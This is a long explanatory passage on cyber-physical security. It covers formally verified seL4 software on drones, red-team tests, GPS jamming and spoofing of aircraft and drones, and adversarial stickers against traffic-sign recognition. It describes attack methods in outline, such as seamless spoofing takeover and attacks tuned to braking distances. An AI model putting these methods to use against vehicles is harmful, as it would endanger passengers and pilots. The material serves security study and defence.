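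Refinement let the researchers prove that components cannot tamper with one another in the short specification, then carry that result down to the code. Authority confinement means that no component can gain more authority than the designers' access policy gives it. Integrity means that no component can change data the policy does not let it change, whatever program it runs. The researchers also proved a form of confidentiality, which prevents a component from learning about another without permission. If the policy gives the camera partition one channel to the mission manager, the worst a hijacked camera computer can do is send the manager bad data.

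The guarantee also depends on setting the kernel up correctly. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in configuring them could create a vulnerability. The tool CAmkES generates the configuration from the designers' component diagram, along with a proof that the two match. Klein and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the verification. Their proof about the program that sets up the partitions covered a detailed model of the program but not its code. The generated communication proofs covered only one kind of channel, and the argument from these theorems to the security of the whole vehicle remained informal.

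The full chain of proofs, down to the binary, applied to seL4 on ARMv7 processors, but the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel Core i7. When Rockwell Collins reported in September 2017, the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had unproven assumptions in the step down to C. The helicopter therefore probably flew with a kernel that lacked the complete proof. Its success is evidence for the design and engineering, but only indirect evidence for the theorem. The proofs were further along for the quadcopter's ARM processor.

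### Six weeks with the source code

HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and that an attacker knew everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the programme concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them at many vehicles at once. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the developers could not guarantee that commands would get through a jammed radio link, and had no simple defence against someone who stole an authorised operator's identity. They reasoned that the software had to obey any properly authorised command because a military operator may have grounds to destroy his own aircraft.

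The attackers, called the red team, first had six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles, their documents and their code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They compromised the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults involving third-party components.

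After 16 months the developers handed over a rebuilt quadcopter. The red team again had the source code and six weeks. Its task this time was to disrupt the vehicle by radio, and it failed. This version did not yet run seL4, but its developers had rewritten much of the software in Ivory and proved that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. The original had accepted unencrypted commands, so authentication without any proof might have stopped some of the first attacks.

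The developers learned more about separation from the next test. The red team started with administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if it had already hacked the camera software, and had six weeks to get out. It did not escape the partition or disrupt the vehicle's operation on either vehicle. In one trial, it attacked the quadcopter from inside during a flight and destroyed the vision software, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working.

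In its final phase, the programme relaxed its assumption about physical access and considered attacks by a disloyal mechanic and a malicious supplier. In one attack on the helicopter, a device in the USB socket planted a virus that tried to spread from the data recorder and disable the camera. In another, the camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Cofer and colleagues report that the upgraded software stopped both attacks.

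A demonstration with the quadcopter in April 2017 showed the effect of separation. The attackers entered the camera's Linux system over Wi-Fi. On an unprotected version with a known type of flaw, they found the encryption keys in memory, replaced them with their own and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". On the protected version, the same search found only blank memory. They then ran a program that copies itself until the computer is overwhelmed, which crashed Linux and the camera software. The operator restarted both from the ground within seconds, and the quadcopter landed where it should.

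In its final report, the red team found "no memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises" in the verified components it assessed. This is strong evidence by the standards of security testing, since the attackers had the source code and, in the later tests, a foothold inside the vehicle. But the published accounts come from people who ran the programme or built the software. The exercises also lacked a control, such as a vehicle that equally careful engineers had partitioned and rewritten without proofs, so the effect of the proofs cannot be separated from that of a good redesign.

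In 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention, and challenged participants to steal it. According to the seL4 project's website, they failed. There were more attackers than in the red team's test, but each had much less time because the convention lasts only a few days.

### What the proof takes for granted

An earlier case shows that a proof can hold even when its assumptions fail. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and its author proved that the translation preserves the meaning of the source. In 2011 John Regehr reported testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. He found bugs in CompCert, but Fisher and colleagues note that these were in an unverified first stage and in the hardware model. In the verified middle of the compiler, he found none of the errors that appeared in every other compiler he tested.

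seL4's proof rests on several assumptions of this kind:

- The processor and memory work correctly. This excludes attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value.
- The code that starts the kernel works. Researchers had not yet verified it in October 2019, according to *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy (2019)*, a set of slides on the project.
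- The proof's simplified model of the memory hardware is accurate. This includes the unit that translates memory addresses and the caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data.
- Devices stay out of memory that does not belong to them. Many devices write to memory directly, so a malicious driver could make one overwrite the kernel. A separate hardware unit can prevent this, but the ARM and Intel proofs in HACMS left that unit out.
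- The program that checks the proof is correct. Heiser (2020), one of seL4's designers, includes this among the assumptions, though only the checker's small core has to be right. The proof about the binary removes the need to trust the C compiler.

These assumptions differ in how much they expose the vehicle. The start-up code runs before a hijacked camera program can interfere, whereas direct access to memory is a risk as long as that program controls a device.

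The confidentiality theorem also doesn't cover timing channels. Two programs that share a cache can affect each other's speed, so one may be able to infer what the other has been doing by timing its own memory accesses, even though no data has passed between them through a declared channel.

In January 2018, eleven months after the helicopter's flight, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws that made timing channels much more dangerous. Modern processors save time by speculative execution, which means starting instructions before knowing whether they should run. If they should not have run, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in the cache. An attacker can make the processor speculatively read a secret byte and use its value to choose which of 256 memory blocks to load. The attacker then times access to each block, and the fastest one reveals the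 byte. Foreshadow, disclosed that August, allowed software in a virtual machine on many Intel processors to read cached data from outside that virtual machine.

These attacks did not refute any theorem about seL4. The confidentiality theorem excluded timing, and the integrity theorem covers changes to data, whereas these attacks read it. The flaw was in the assumptions about the environment, E in the earlier formula, because the hardware leaked more information than the model allowed for.

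The practical damage could still be serious. The quadcopter's designers argued that its keys could not leak because only the cryptographic component had access to them. An attacker who read a key through the cache could send commands that passed every check, and the vehicle would obey them. Cofer and colleagues had no simple remedy for a stolen identity of this kind. The integrity theorem would hold throughout the attack. The red team finished its work before these flaws became public, so its results are weak evidence of whether such an attack would have succeeded.

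Operating systems can reduce the leak, for example by clearing caches when they switch between partitions, but this makes the system somewhat slower. The 2019 slides still listed timing channels as work in progress.

### The price of a proof

seL4 took two person-years to design and write, and 11 more to prove correct. Its developers spent another nine on proof methods and tools. The correctness proof runs to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of C. By the time Klein and colleagues added up all the proofs specific to seL4, including the later security theorems, the total had reached 18 person-years.

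They compare this with L4Ka::Pistachio, an unverified microkernel of similar size that took six person-years. Including its two years of development, seL4 took about 3.3 times as much effort. They also estimate that conventional certification at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security, would have taken more than 45.9 person-years. That figure comes from a costing formula, so the claim that proof takes less effort than certification is less well supported than the comparison with Pistachio. Heiser puts seL4 at about $400 per line of code, Pistachio at $100 to $150, and INTEGRITY, a commercial system, at $1,000.

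The verified software was only slightly slower. Fisher and colleagues report that a standard message between programs takes 227 processor cycles on seL4, compared with 206 on an unverified kernel. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

Klein and colleagues say that developers can reuse the existing proofs for a new system that suits their approach, which cuts the proof effort from years to weeks. Most of the people who rebuilt the helicopter's software were Boeing engineers with no specialist training in proof. Moving the kernel to a different kind of processor takes more work, however. The Intel version changed about half the code and affected nearly all the existing models and proofs. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit for the most demanding proof methods at around 100,000 lines of code, and expected that nobody would ever verify all software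 to that standard.

DARPA has continued to work on reducing the cost. Its Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme developed tools for designing systems like the helicopter's to resist attack. A later programme, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary software engineers build verified code and repair the proofs when the code changes. The cost figures above come from seL4's makers and the programme's managers and mostly describe one small kernel written by experts, so they are a poor basis for estimating the cost of a whole vehicle's software.

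### False information through a permitted channel

Separation stops a hijacked camera computer from taking the controls, but the computer can still send false data. The quadcopter's vision software looks for objects of a chosen colour and draws a rectangle around each one. It also streams video to the ground over Wi-Fi, but the rectangles are the only data it may pass to the rest of the vehicle's software. The receiving software can check that a rectangle's numbers make sense, but it cannot check that the object exists. A hijacked computer can therefore report a nonexistent object without violating any theorem, because the designers deliberately allowed it to send rectangles.

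Such a message can affect the helicopter's flight. In one navigation mode, the helicopter circles the point the camera is pointed at, so whoever controls the camera can influence where the helicopter goes without leaving the camera's partition.

Partly for this reason, the developers added a geofence, software that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area. It compares the helicopter's position and velocity with the area's boundary and, if the helicopter is about to cross, makes it circle inside instead. Fisher and colleagues report that the developers proved the geofence correct and that seL4 protects it from tampering. In the final tests, neither the mechanic's malware nor the hijacked camera could make the helicopter leave the area.

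This is the best reply to the objection that a verified kernel guarantees too little. The geofence limits the damage even if the camera's picture is wrong. With separation, the guarantee also no longer depends on the very implausible assumption that the old camera software on Linux has no exploitable flaws. The designers have much less to trust, though they still rely on the kernel, the hardware and a few critical components.

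How much this helps depends on what can go wrong inside the limit. The helicopter's fence is a flat rectangle with no minimum height, so it would not by itself prevent a crash within the permitted area. Both vehicles could also fly without the camera. A driverless car that relies on cameras cannot simply carry on when they fail, because much of its driving depends on the software that interprets the images.

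That software usually includes a learned component, which engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand. They can put it in its own partition and prove that no other program tampers with it, but it may still mistake a pedestrian for a shadow. Nobody can prove that it recognizes pedestrians correctly, because nobody has a mathematical specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Klein and colleagues accept that their method becomes less useful when security depends on large or numerous trusted components. A small verified monitor could still trigger a safe stop if it can detect when one is necessary.

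Boeing's engineers used a simulator to show how falsely detecting a landing can bring down a helicopter. The helicopter's controls respond less strongly on the ground than in the air. When the engineers made the software register a landing during flight, the weaker response could no longer keep the helicopter stable. A verified version of the calculation withstood a simulated attack that caused an arithmetic error, but even a correct calculation can give the wrong answer if the sensor data is false. The geofence has the same weakness because it relies on the helicopter's position, which is calculated partly from satellite signals.

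## Satellite navigation that can be jammed or faked

Many outdoor vehicles, like Boeing's helicopter, get their position partly from satellites. The United States runs the best-known system, GPS. Russia, China and Europe run others, and engineers call them all GNSS, short for global navigation satellite systems.

A GPS satellite orbits about 20,200 kilometres up and continually broadcasts a coded signal, together with the time and data about its own orbit. The receiver measures how long the code took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is never quite right, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres, so the receiver treats the clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite i,

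ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where ρᵢ is the measured distance, x the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. A position has three coordinates, so with b there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites. The solution includes the exact time, which is why many devices also use GPS as a clock.

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming transmits noise on the same frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out the satellites. Spoofing broadcasts counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a false position, a false time or both. Civil signals follow a published format. Most devices accept whatever they receive, according to slides from the US aviation regulator, the FAA. A crew usually notices jamming at once because systems report that they have lost the signal, but a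 spoofed receiver may keep showing a position with no warning that it is wrong.

### One faulty satellite, or a consistent set of false ones

The designers of aircraft receivers expected wrong signals to be accidental rather than deliberate. Aircraft have used receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) since the mid-1990s, according to Blanch (2012). It gives the crew a bound on the position error, which can be as tight as 0.3 nautical miles. Stanford GPS Lab's *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* explains that the receiver uses more satellites than it needs and checks whether the extra distance measurements agree with the computed position. A fifth satellite lets it detect that one signal is wrong, and a sixth lets it identify which one, according to the technical glossary ITWissen.info.

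As a simplified example of the method, suppose a drone with an accurate clock flies along a straight track, so that its position is the only unknown. Four radio beacons stand on the track, and the drone is known to be between A and B. Its true position is 400 metres. Beacon B is at 1,000 metres, so a measured distance of 601 metres to B puts the drone at 399. The table gives the position, in metres, that each beacon's signal implies.

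| | A (at 0) | B (at 1,000) | C (at 3,000) | D (at −2,000) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 402 | 399 | 401 | 398 | 400 |
| C is faulty | 402 | 399 | 551 | 398 | 437.5 |
| All four are fake | 702 | 699 | 701 | 698 | 700 |

When C is faulty, the receiver leaves out each beacon in turn. Without C, the other three lie within 3 metres of their average. If it leaves out any other beacon, C lies at least 100 metres from the average. The receiver therefore rejects C and correctly reports about 400 metres.

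In the last row, an attacker has calculated the signals that a drone at 700 metres would receive. These signals are exactly as consistent with one another as the genuine ones in the first row, so the receiver has no basis for rejecting them. It reports a position that is 300 metres wrong, with the same confidence as for the genuine signals.

Moazedi, Mosavi and De Andrés (2026), in *An Anti-spoofing Algorithm using a Kalman Filter based ARAIM Algorithm*, state that RAIM assumes simultaneous errors on several satellites are highly unlikely. This is reasonable for satellites that fail independently, but a single transmitter can imitate all of them. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, notes that RAIM was not designed to protect against spoofing. RAIM can still help when a receiver picks up a few fake signals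 among many real ones, but looking for more faults soon becomes laborious. With ten satellites, there are 10 ways to leave out one, 45 to leave out two and 252 to leave out five, and by then the fake signals may outnumber the real ones.

### When three sensors depend on one signal

Engineers often protect against a bad sensor by fitting three and using the middle reading. If one sensor is wrong, the result still falls within the range of the two good readings, however large the error. If each sensor fails independently on 1 flight in 1,000, two or more will fail on about 3 flights in a million.

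Now suppose that on 1 flight in 10,000 a single event makes all three false, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The total rises to about 103 in a million, and better sensors can remove only 3 of those. As with the warehouse shelf, the rate no longer holds once somebody causes the event on purpose.

OPSGROUP describes how a false GPS position can disable an airliner's two other sources of position, which are radio beacons on the ground and an inertial unit. The inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation and adds up the aircraft's movements from a known starting point. Many units built since about 2010 use GPS to correct their drift, so the false position gets into their main output, although they also calculate a purely inertial one. The navigation computer looks up where each radio beacon is and discards those that seem too far away, so if GPS puts the aircraft in the wrong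 country, the computer may discard the genuine beacons nearby. Newer computers choose the source that seems most accurate, which may be a spoofed GPS receiver that reports high accuracy.

### The capture of a drone in 2012

In December 2011, Iran captured an American surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that his side had jammed the drone's communications and spoofed its GPS. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the claims highly questionable. To find out how hard it would be to do this to a civil drone, they tried it on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security.

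Their target was the University of Texas's own Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long and similar to those police forces used. The drone, in its standard configuration, hovered about 60 feet up while the team's transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 metres away. The transmitter first produced signals that matched the real ones to within a few metres at the drone's antenna. It then broadcast them at slightly higher power, and the receiver began following the fake signals without any jump in position that might have raised an alarm. When the operator introduced a false drift in one direction, the autopilot corrected by flying in the other.

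The drone measured its height with an altimeter, not GPS, but fake GPS signals could still distort its height estimate. Its software was a Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts a vehicle's state and then corrects the prediction with new measurements. The filter used vertical speed from GPS to predict the height. Suppose that once a second it adds the reported climb to its last height estimate and then moves the result a fifth of the way towards the altimeter reading. If the fake signals report a climb of 2 metres a second while the drone hovers, the estimate settles 8 metres too high, and the autopilot descends 8 metres to compensate. In the last three captures, the operator used this dependence on GPS speed to force the real drone sharply downwards.

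The team showed short-term control of a drone in three dimensions, though a safety pilot had to keep it from drifting out of control. Steering a drone to a chosen place would be much harder, because the attacker must know its true position to within metres and predict how its autopilot will react. Crashing a drone requires less skill, and Shepard and colleagues believed that an inexpensive commercial signal simulator would be enough to disrupt one. They also estimated that more than 100 university researchers could build a transmitter like theirs with a year's work. They tested one model at short range, but reported that the same method had captured every civil receiver they had tried.

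### From a rare event to a daily one

Interference became a problem for aircraft and ships after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026). *Šogad dubultojies GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā* (LASI.LV, 2025) reports that Latvia's air traffic company counted 26 GPS disturbances in the country's airspace in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,228 in the first eleven months of 2025. An engineer who had estimated the risk from the 2022 figure would have been wrong by a factor of more than 40 within three years. Disturbances increased because armed forces had found a reason to interfere, not because the satellites and receivers had become less reliable.

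*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' association IATA, uses data that aircraft record automatically, which makes it more reliable than counts of pilots' reports. Worldwide, GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The worst areas include the Baltic, the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean and the Middle East, but IATA also lists parts of India, Myanmar, South America and Africa.

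The near-standstill in 2025 is only partly reassuring, because these figures count lost signals and IATA was still developing a way to count false ones. According to IATA's annual safety results (2026), airline reports of jamming rose by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose by 193 per cent. OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in the summer of 2024, up from 300 earlier that year. Hunt cites a tracking firm's figure of about 900 flights a day with GPS interference of any kind in spring 2026, but this may not be comparable with OPSGROUP's figure.

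Reports of a single incident can disagree about how many aircraft it affected. On 9 November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands and the North Sea lost GPS for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) puts the number at around 50, and UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) at about 80. Freedom Bunker's *‘First Time This Far West’* (2026), citing The Telegraph, reports a later analysis that counted about 140. Seven of the aircraft had trouble with satellite-guided approaches to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, but all landed safely. The analyst placed the transmitter at sea north of the island of Texel. A Russian arms convoy with a naval escort was in the area, but he neither identified it as the source nor ruled it out.

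### Other functions that use the same signal

GPS interference affects more than an aircraft's position, because aircraft makers have connected GPS to many other systems. In a spoofed aircraft, the clock may show the wrong time and pass it on, the weather radar may fail to detect thunderstorms, and the emergency beacon may send rescuers to the wrong place. A false position spreads through permitted channels, like the false data from the helicopter's camera computer. Crews cannot isolate the GPS receiver from these systems, which OPSGROUP identifies as a major problem.

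OPSGROUP's greatest concern is the terrain warning system. The basic version measures height above the ground by radio, and spoofing doesn't affect it. The enhanced version compares the aircraft's position and GPS altitude with a terrain map to warn of mountains ahead. If the position or altitude is false, it may sound a pull-up alarm when the aircraft is flying safely at cruising height. Pilots have become used to these false alarms, and some switch the function off. The head of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that he feared pilots would stop trusting critical safety systems. Getting used to false alarms could make crews slower to react to a real warning. May-Chahal and colleagues found that technical threat lists leave out this kind of human adaptation.

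A receiver can also go wrong hours after the attack has ended. OPSGROUP explains how:

1. The spoofer broadcasts false orbit data for satellites that are still below the horizon, with a time stamp some hours in the future.
2. The aircraft leaves the area and the receiver picks up the genuine satellites overhead. Position and time look right again.
3. Later, the satellites from the first step rise. The receiver still has false orbit data for them, and the future time stamp makes those data seem newer than the genuine broadcast, so it keeps them.
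4. It combines real signals with false orbits, and the position gets worse as more of these satellites rise.

OPSGROUP considers this scenario plausible and suggests it may explain the erratic track of a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, which had encountered spoofing early in its journey. Only a full reset reliably clears the receiver. In an IATA sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference.

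So far, the backups have mostly worked. By IATA's count, airlines based in the Middle East and North Africa have had no deaths on board since 2019, despite heavy interference in the region. But fatal accidents are so rare that a moderate increase in risk might not show up for years. Airliners also have two pilots, air traffic controllers to guide them and radio aids on the ground, so their record is weak evidence of how safe a drone with none of these would be.

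A crash in New Mexico has raised doubts about the safety margin even when a crew is aboard. On the night of 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flew into the Capitan Mountains during military jamming that the authorities had announced in advance, and all four people on board died. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) from the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, the crew had told the controller they had lost GPS. The military stopped jamming at the controllers' request. When the pilots said they could see their destination and would land visually, a supervisor told the military it could resume jamming, and the aircraft hit the mountain about five minutes later.

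The preliminary report gives no cause. An expert interviewed by the Associated Press asked why a crew who could see the runway would fly into a mountain, but there was no moon, and an unlit ridge is harder to see than a town. Todd Humphreys, whose team had captured the drone at White Sands in 2012, explains the jamming in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). Some tests on the range involve spoofing, and the Army had placed jammers around the perimeter to drown out the false signals before they could mislead civil aircraft. Leaving pilots without a GPS position is usually safer than risking a false one, but it assumes that they can navigate without GPS. One of three other aircraft that lost GPS that night struggled to identify a ground beacon and needed extra help.

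### How countermeasures age in war

Military receivers can use an encrypted GPS signal that is very hard to fake. After the Iranian incident, some experts suggested that an attacker might jam this signal and spoof the civil one, if the drone's designers had made it fall back on civil GPS. This was conjecture in 2012, but by 2024 OPSGROUP reported that one state was using much the same method. It jammed the frequency that carries the military code to force receivers onto the open civil signal, then faked the civil signal. The designers had presumably added the fallback to cope with faults, but it gave the attacker a way around the encryption.

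The next countermeasure may also protect aircraft only briefly. IATA's remedies include receivers that use several satellite systems and more than one frequency, which are harder to attack because the attacker has to divide his power among more signals. OPSGROUP expects such receivers to give only very short-term protection, in some areas, because spoofers can add the new signals by changing a few settings. Stronger jammers for GPS's second civil frequency were already appearing in some conflict zones in 2024, before aircraft receivers had begun to use it. An attacker can change settings in minutes, while an airline may need years to get a new receiver approved and fitted to its fleet.

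Most of the aircraft in these figures were affected by interference aimed at something else. OPSGROUP found no case of a direct attack on a particular civil aircraft, and armed forces usually interfere with GPS to protect themselves from drones and missiles. The false signals that reach airliners are therefore often crude, with impossible jumps in position or dates in the future. A defence that recognises these signs might work well against today's interference but fail against an attacker who matches the real signals as carefully as the Texas team did.

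### What each remedy assumes

Shepard and colleagues describe two ways for satellites to authenticate their broadcasts, using either a digital signature in the navigation data or unpredictable sections in the ranging code. A receiver can check either one, and an attacker cannot forge it without the secret key. Under the 2012 proposals, a receiver could check each satellite only once every five minutes, which is a quarter of the Hornet Mini's flying time. Europe's Galileo satellites now broadcast signed navigation data to civil users. Authentication assumes that the key stays secret. It also assumes that the receiver can recognise a genuine signal that somebody has recorded and sent again late, because such a signal has a valid signature but gives a false distance. Authentication does not prevent jamming.

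A receiver can instead look for physical signs of an attack. A power meter will detect a fake signal much stronger than the satellites' signals, but probably not one that is only slightly stronger. Distortion can reveal that a real and a fake signal overlap, but reflections from buildings cause similar distortion. Several antennas can provide further checks, at extra cost. Shepard and colleagues wanted regulators to require civil drones over 18 pounds to pass four standard attack scenarios in a laboratory. This would have set a useful minimum, but fixed scenarios don't represent an attacker who adapts, and the 10-pound drone they had captured would have been exempt.

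Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it by radio. However, its errors grow with time, and it assumes a correct starting point. OPSGROUP notes that a crew who set up the unit on the ground with a spoofed position will carry that error into the air. Attackers can also use sound to interfere with inertial sensors. Pajic's *Securing Autonomy for Contested World* describes a drone that detects such interference and recovers in flight. In one experiment, it recovered repeatedly from half-second pulses sent every two seconds. It relied on other sensors to recover, including satellite navigation, so an attack on both the inertial sensors and satellite navigation might defeat it.

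Cross-checks between sensors have a theoretical limit as well. Let P describe the sensor data of a normal flight and Q the data of an attacked one. Pajic calls an attack ε-stealthy if

KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²))

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q differs from P. It follows that no detector can catch attacks at a rate more than ε above its rate of false alarms. If ε is 0.01, a detector that raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal flights will catch at most 6 per cent of attacked ones. Pajic's result concerns vehicles that would become unstable without control but are stable with it, as a hovering drone typically is. If the attacker can falsify enough of the sensors, and makes the false data follow the vehicle's own laws of motion, he can push it as far off course as he likes while keeping ε as small as he likes. A sensor he cannot reach would break this argument,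 so independence matters more than the number of sensors.

Cameras are a promising way to check a vehicle's position without satellites. Lancaster and Cranfield researchers in the TAS-S project built a system that estimates a vehicle's movement from a stereo camera, a laser scanner and inertial sensors, and switches from GPS to this estimate if the two disagree. The designers must choose how much disagreement to allow, because ordinary drift will trigger the switch if the limit is too low, and a patient attacker can shift the position gradually if it is too high. The camera also needs enough light and recognisable features in view, which it may not have at night over the North Sea.

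The team reported robust detection of spoofing, but they developed and tested the system on KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving on roads. The recorded car follows the same route whatever the software computes, so the test could not show what happens when a navigation error changes the vehicle's path and thus its later camera images. It also could not show how the system copes with a drone's height and motion. Visual navigation adapts poorly to new places when training data are scarce, so a related Cranfield design lets vehicles train on their own images and share what they learn.

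TAS-S tested one part of this work in outdoor flights: an emergency function that uses the camera and laser scanner to find a landing site if a drone gets into trouble. It chooses the nearest patch of ground that is level and smooth enough. This gives the drone a form of safe stop that does not need satellites to find a site. However, the function treats level, smooth ground as safe, and a stretch of motorway could pass both checks.

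## Stickers on traffic signs, from the laboratory to cars on sale

Anyone can change what a camera sees, although nobody can jam it by radio. Many cars on sale use a camera behind the windscreen to read traffic signs. Some only display the sign to the driver, while others also act on it. A neural network, a common kind of learned component, processes each video frame and outputs the type and location of any sign it detects.

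An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network give the wrong answer. On the road, attackers usually use stickers or a printed poster. A hiding attack makes the network miss a real sign, so a driver who relies on the system might run through a junction. An appearing attack makes the network report a sign that isn't there, so a car that reacts to signs by itself might brake for no reason.

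### From a fooled network to a headline

In 2017 *Fortune* reported that simple stickers could trick self-driving cars, although researchers had so far tested them on neural networks and not on cars. Specialists were less certain, and that year Jiajun Lu and three colleagues published a paper called "No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles". But later the same year, Lu and two of those colleagues published patterns that kept a network from detecting a sign.

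*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used real printed patterns to hide a sign or make one appear. Only two tested a car on sale. One used a single unnamed model in 2022 and the other a single Tesla model in 2024, and both tried each attack only once.

An attack that fools a neural network may still fail against a car for two reasons. First, the attacker may not know the car's network. An attacker with white-box access can use the network's internal values to calculate which changes to a picture will mislead it, while one with black-box access sees at most its inputs and outputs. Because carmakers keep their networks secret, an attacker would normally design the pattern on a public network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the car's network. Second, the car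 may not act on the network's mistake, because more software lies between the camera and the brakes.

### Missed frames and missed stop lines

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied the second problem in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Earlier researchers had measured success at the component level, as the share of video frames in which the network missed the sign. This team also measured it at the system level, by whether the car crossed the stop line.

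A program called a tracker sits between the network and the brakes and smooths out the network's mistakes. It registers a sign once the network has recognised it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after the network has missed it for a longer run of frames. To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker must ensure that the tracker does not have the sign registered when the car reaches the last point where it can still brake in time.

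The team printed stop signs carrying five attacks from earlier papers, filmed them from the driving lane at distances of 45 to 4 metres, and measured how often four networks recognised each sign at each distance. They then simulated a car driving at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, with its network missing the sign at the measured rates. The car never crossed the stop line, even though the attacks hid the sign in about 45 per cent of frames on average. At 30 miles an hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and under one of the attacks the network still recognised the sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

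The team thought the earlier designers had aimed at the wrong distances. Those designers had given equal weight to every size at which the sign might appear in the picture. As a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign looks small for most of the way and large only at the end, when the car can no longer stop and hiding the sign achieves nothing. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances that matter for braking. The rate of violations rose from zero to about 70 per cent of runs on average, though it ranged from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the network and the speed. They had white-box access to each network, so these figures are weak evidence about an attacker who has to rely on transfer.

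The finding that the earlier attacks had no effect also depended on how hard the simulated car braked. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 35 miles an hour, that is about 20 metres under hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, and about 36 metres under gentler braking at 3.4. One of the earlier attacks hid the sign in 96 per cent of frames between 30 and 35 metres, but in only 12 per cent between 20 and 25. The hard-braking car therefore recognised the sign in time and never crossed the line, while the car that braked more gently crossed it in half the runs under one setting of the tracker. Across six combinations of braking and tracker settings, the earlier attack caused violations in 18 per cent of runs and the redesigned one in about 98 per cent.

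An earlier attack on pedestrian detection, which used a printed T-shirt to hide the wearer from the network, was much more effective than the stop-sign attacks. In the same kind of simulation, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs, and the redesign raised this to 82 per cent. A tracker and a planner filter out only some of a network's mistakes, depending on the object, the distance and the settings.

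### Thirty combinations on four cars

The same researchers, with one new colleague, then tested whether attacks transfer to real cars. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. By agreement with the makers, they say only that the four are among five named models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. One car could read only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

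They chose the three hiding attacks that earlier researchers had shown to transfer between networks in the physical world. They generated each attack on two public networks, which gave six patterns for each sign. With two cars that read stop signs and three that read speed limits, this made 30 combinations of pattern and car. The original researchers had not published their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks. On the networks used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better, so poor copying is unlikely to explain failure on the cars.

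The team drove each car past the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, three times per combination. They started about 50 metres away and kept to the 5 mile-an-hour limit. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before reaching it or a speed limit sign on passing it. All the cars displayed every unaltered sign.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6 per cent. Those papers were also a poor guide to which attack would work:

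| Attack | Transfer to other research networks in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| From 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| From 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, the one that also reads speed limits. Two of the six patterns fooled that function every time in the test, and the car did worse than the research networks had. The team reported this to the manufacturer. They suggest that the maker may have tuned the network to avoid false alarms, or that newer designs take a long time to reach production cars, but they could not inspect the software to check.

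An average of 6.67 per cent is the wrong figure for judging the threat to an owner of that car, because it describes an attacker who picks a pattern and a car at random. A more careful attacker would rent the model he wants to fool, try all the patterns, and put up the one that works. The team did much the same thing in a little over two hours per car. For the other three cars, the test suggests that none of the patterns would have worked, and he would have had to give up or develop something new.

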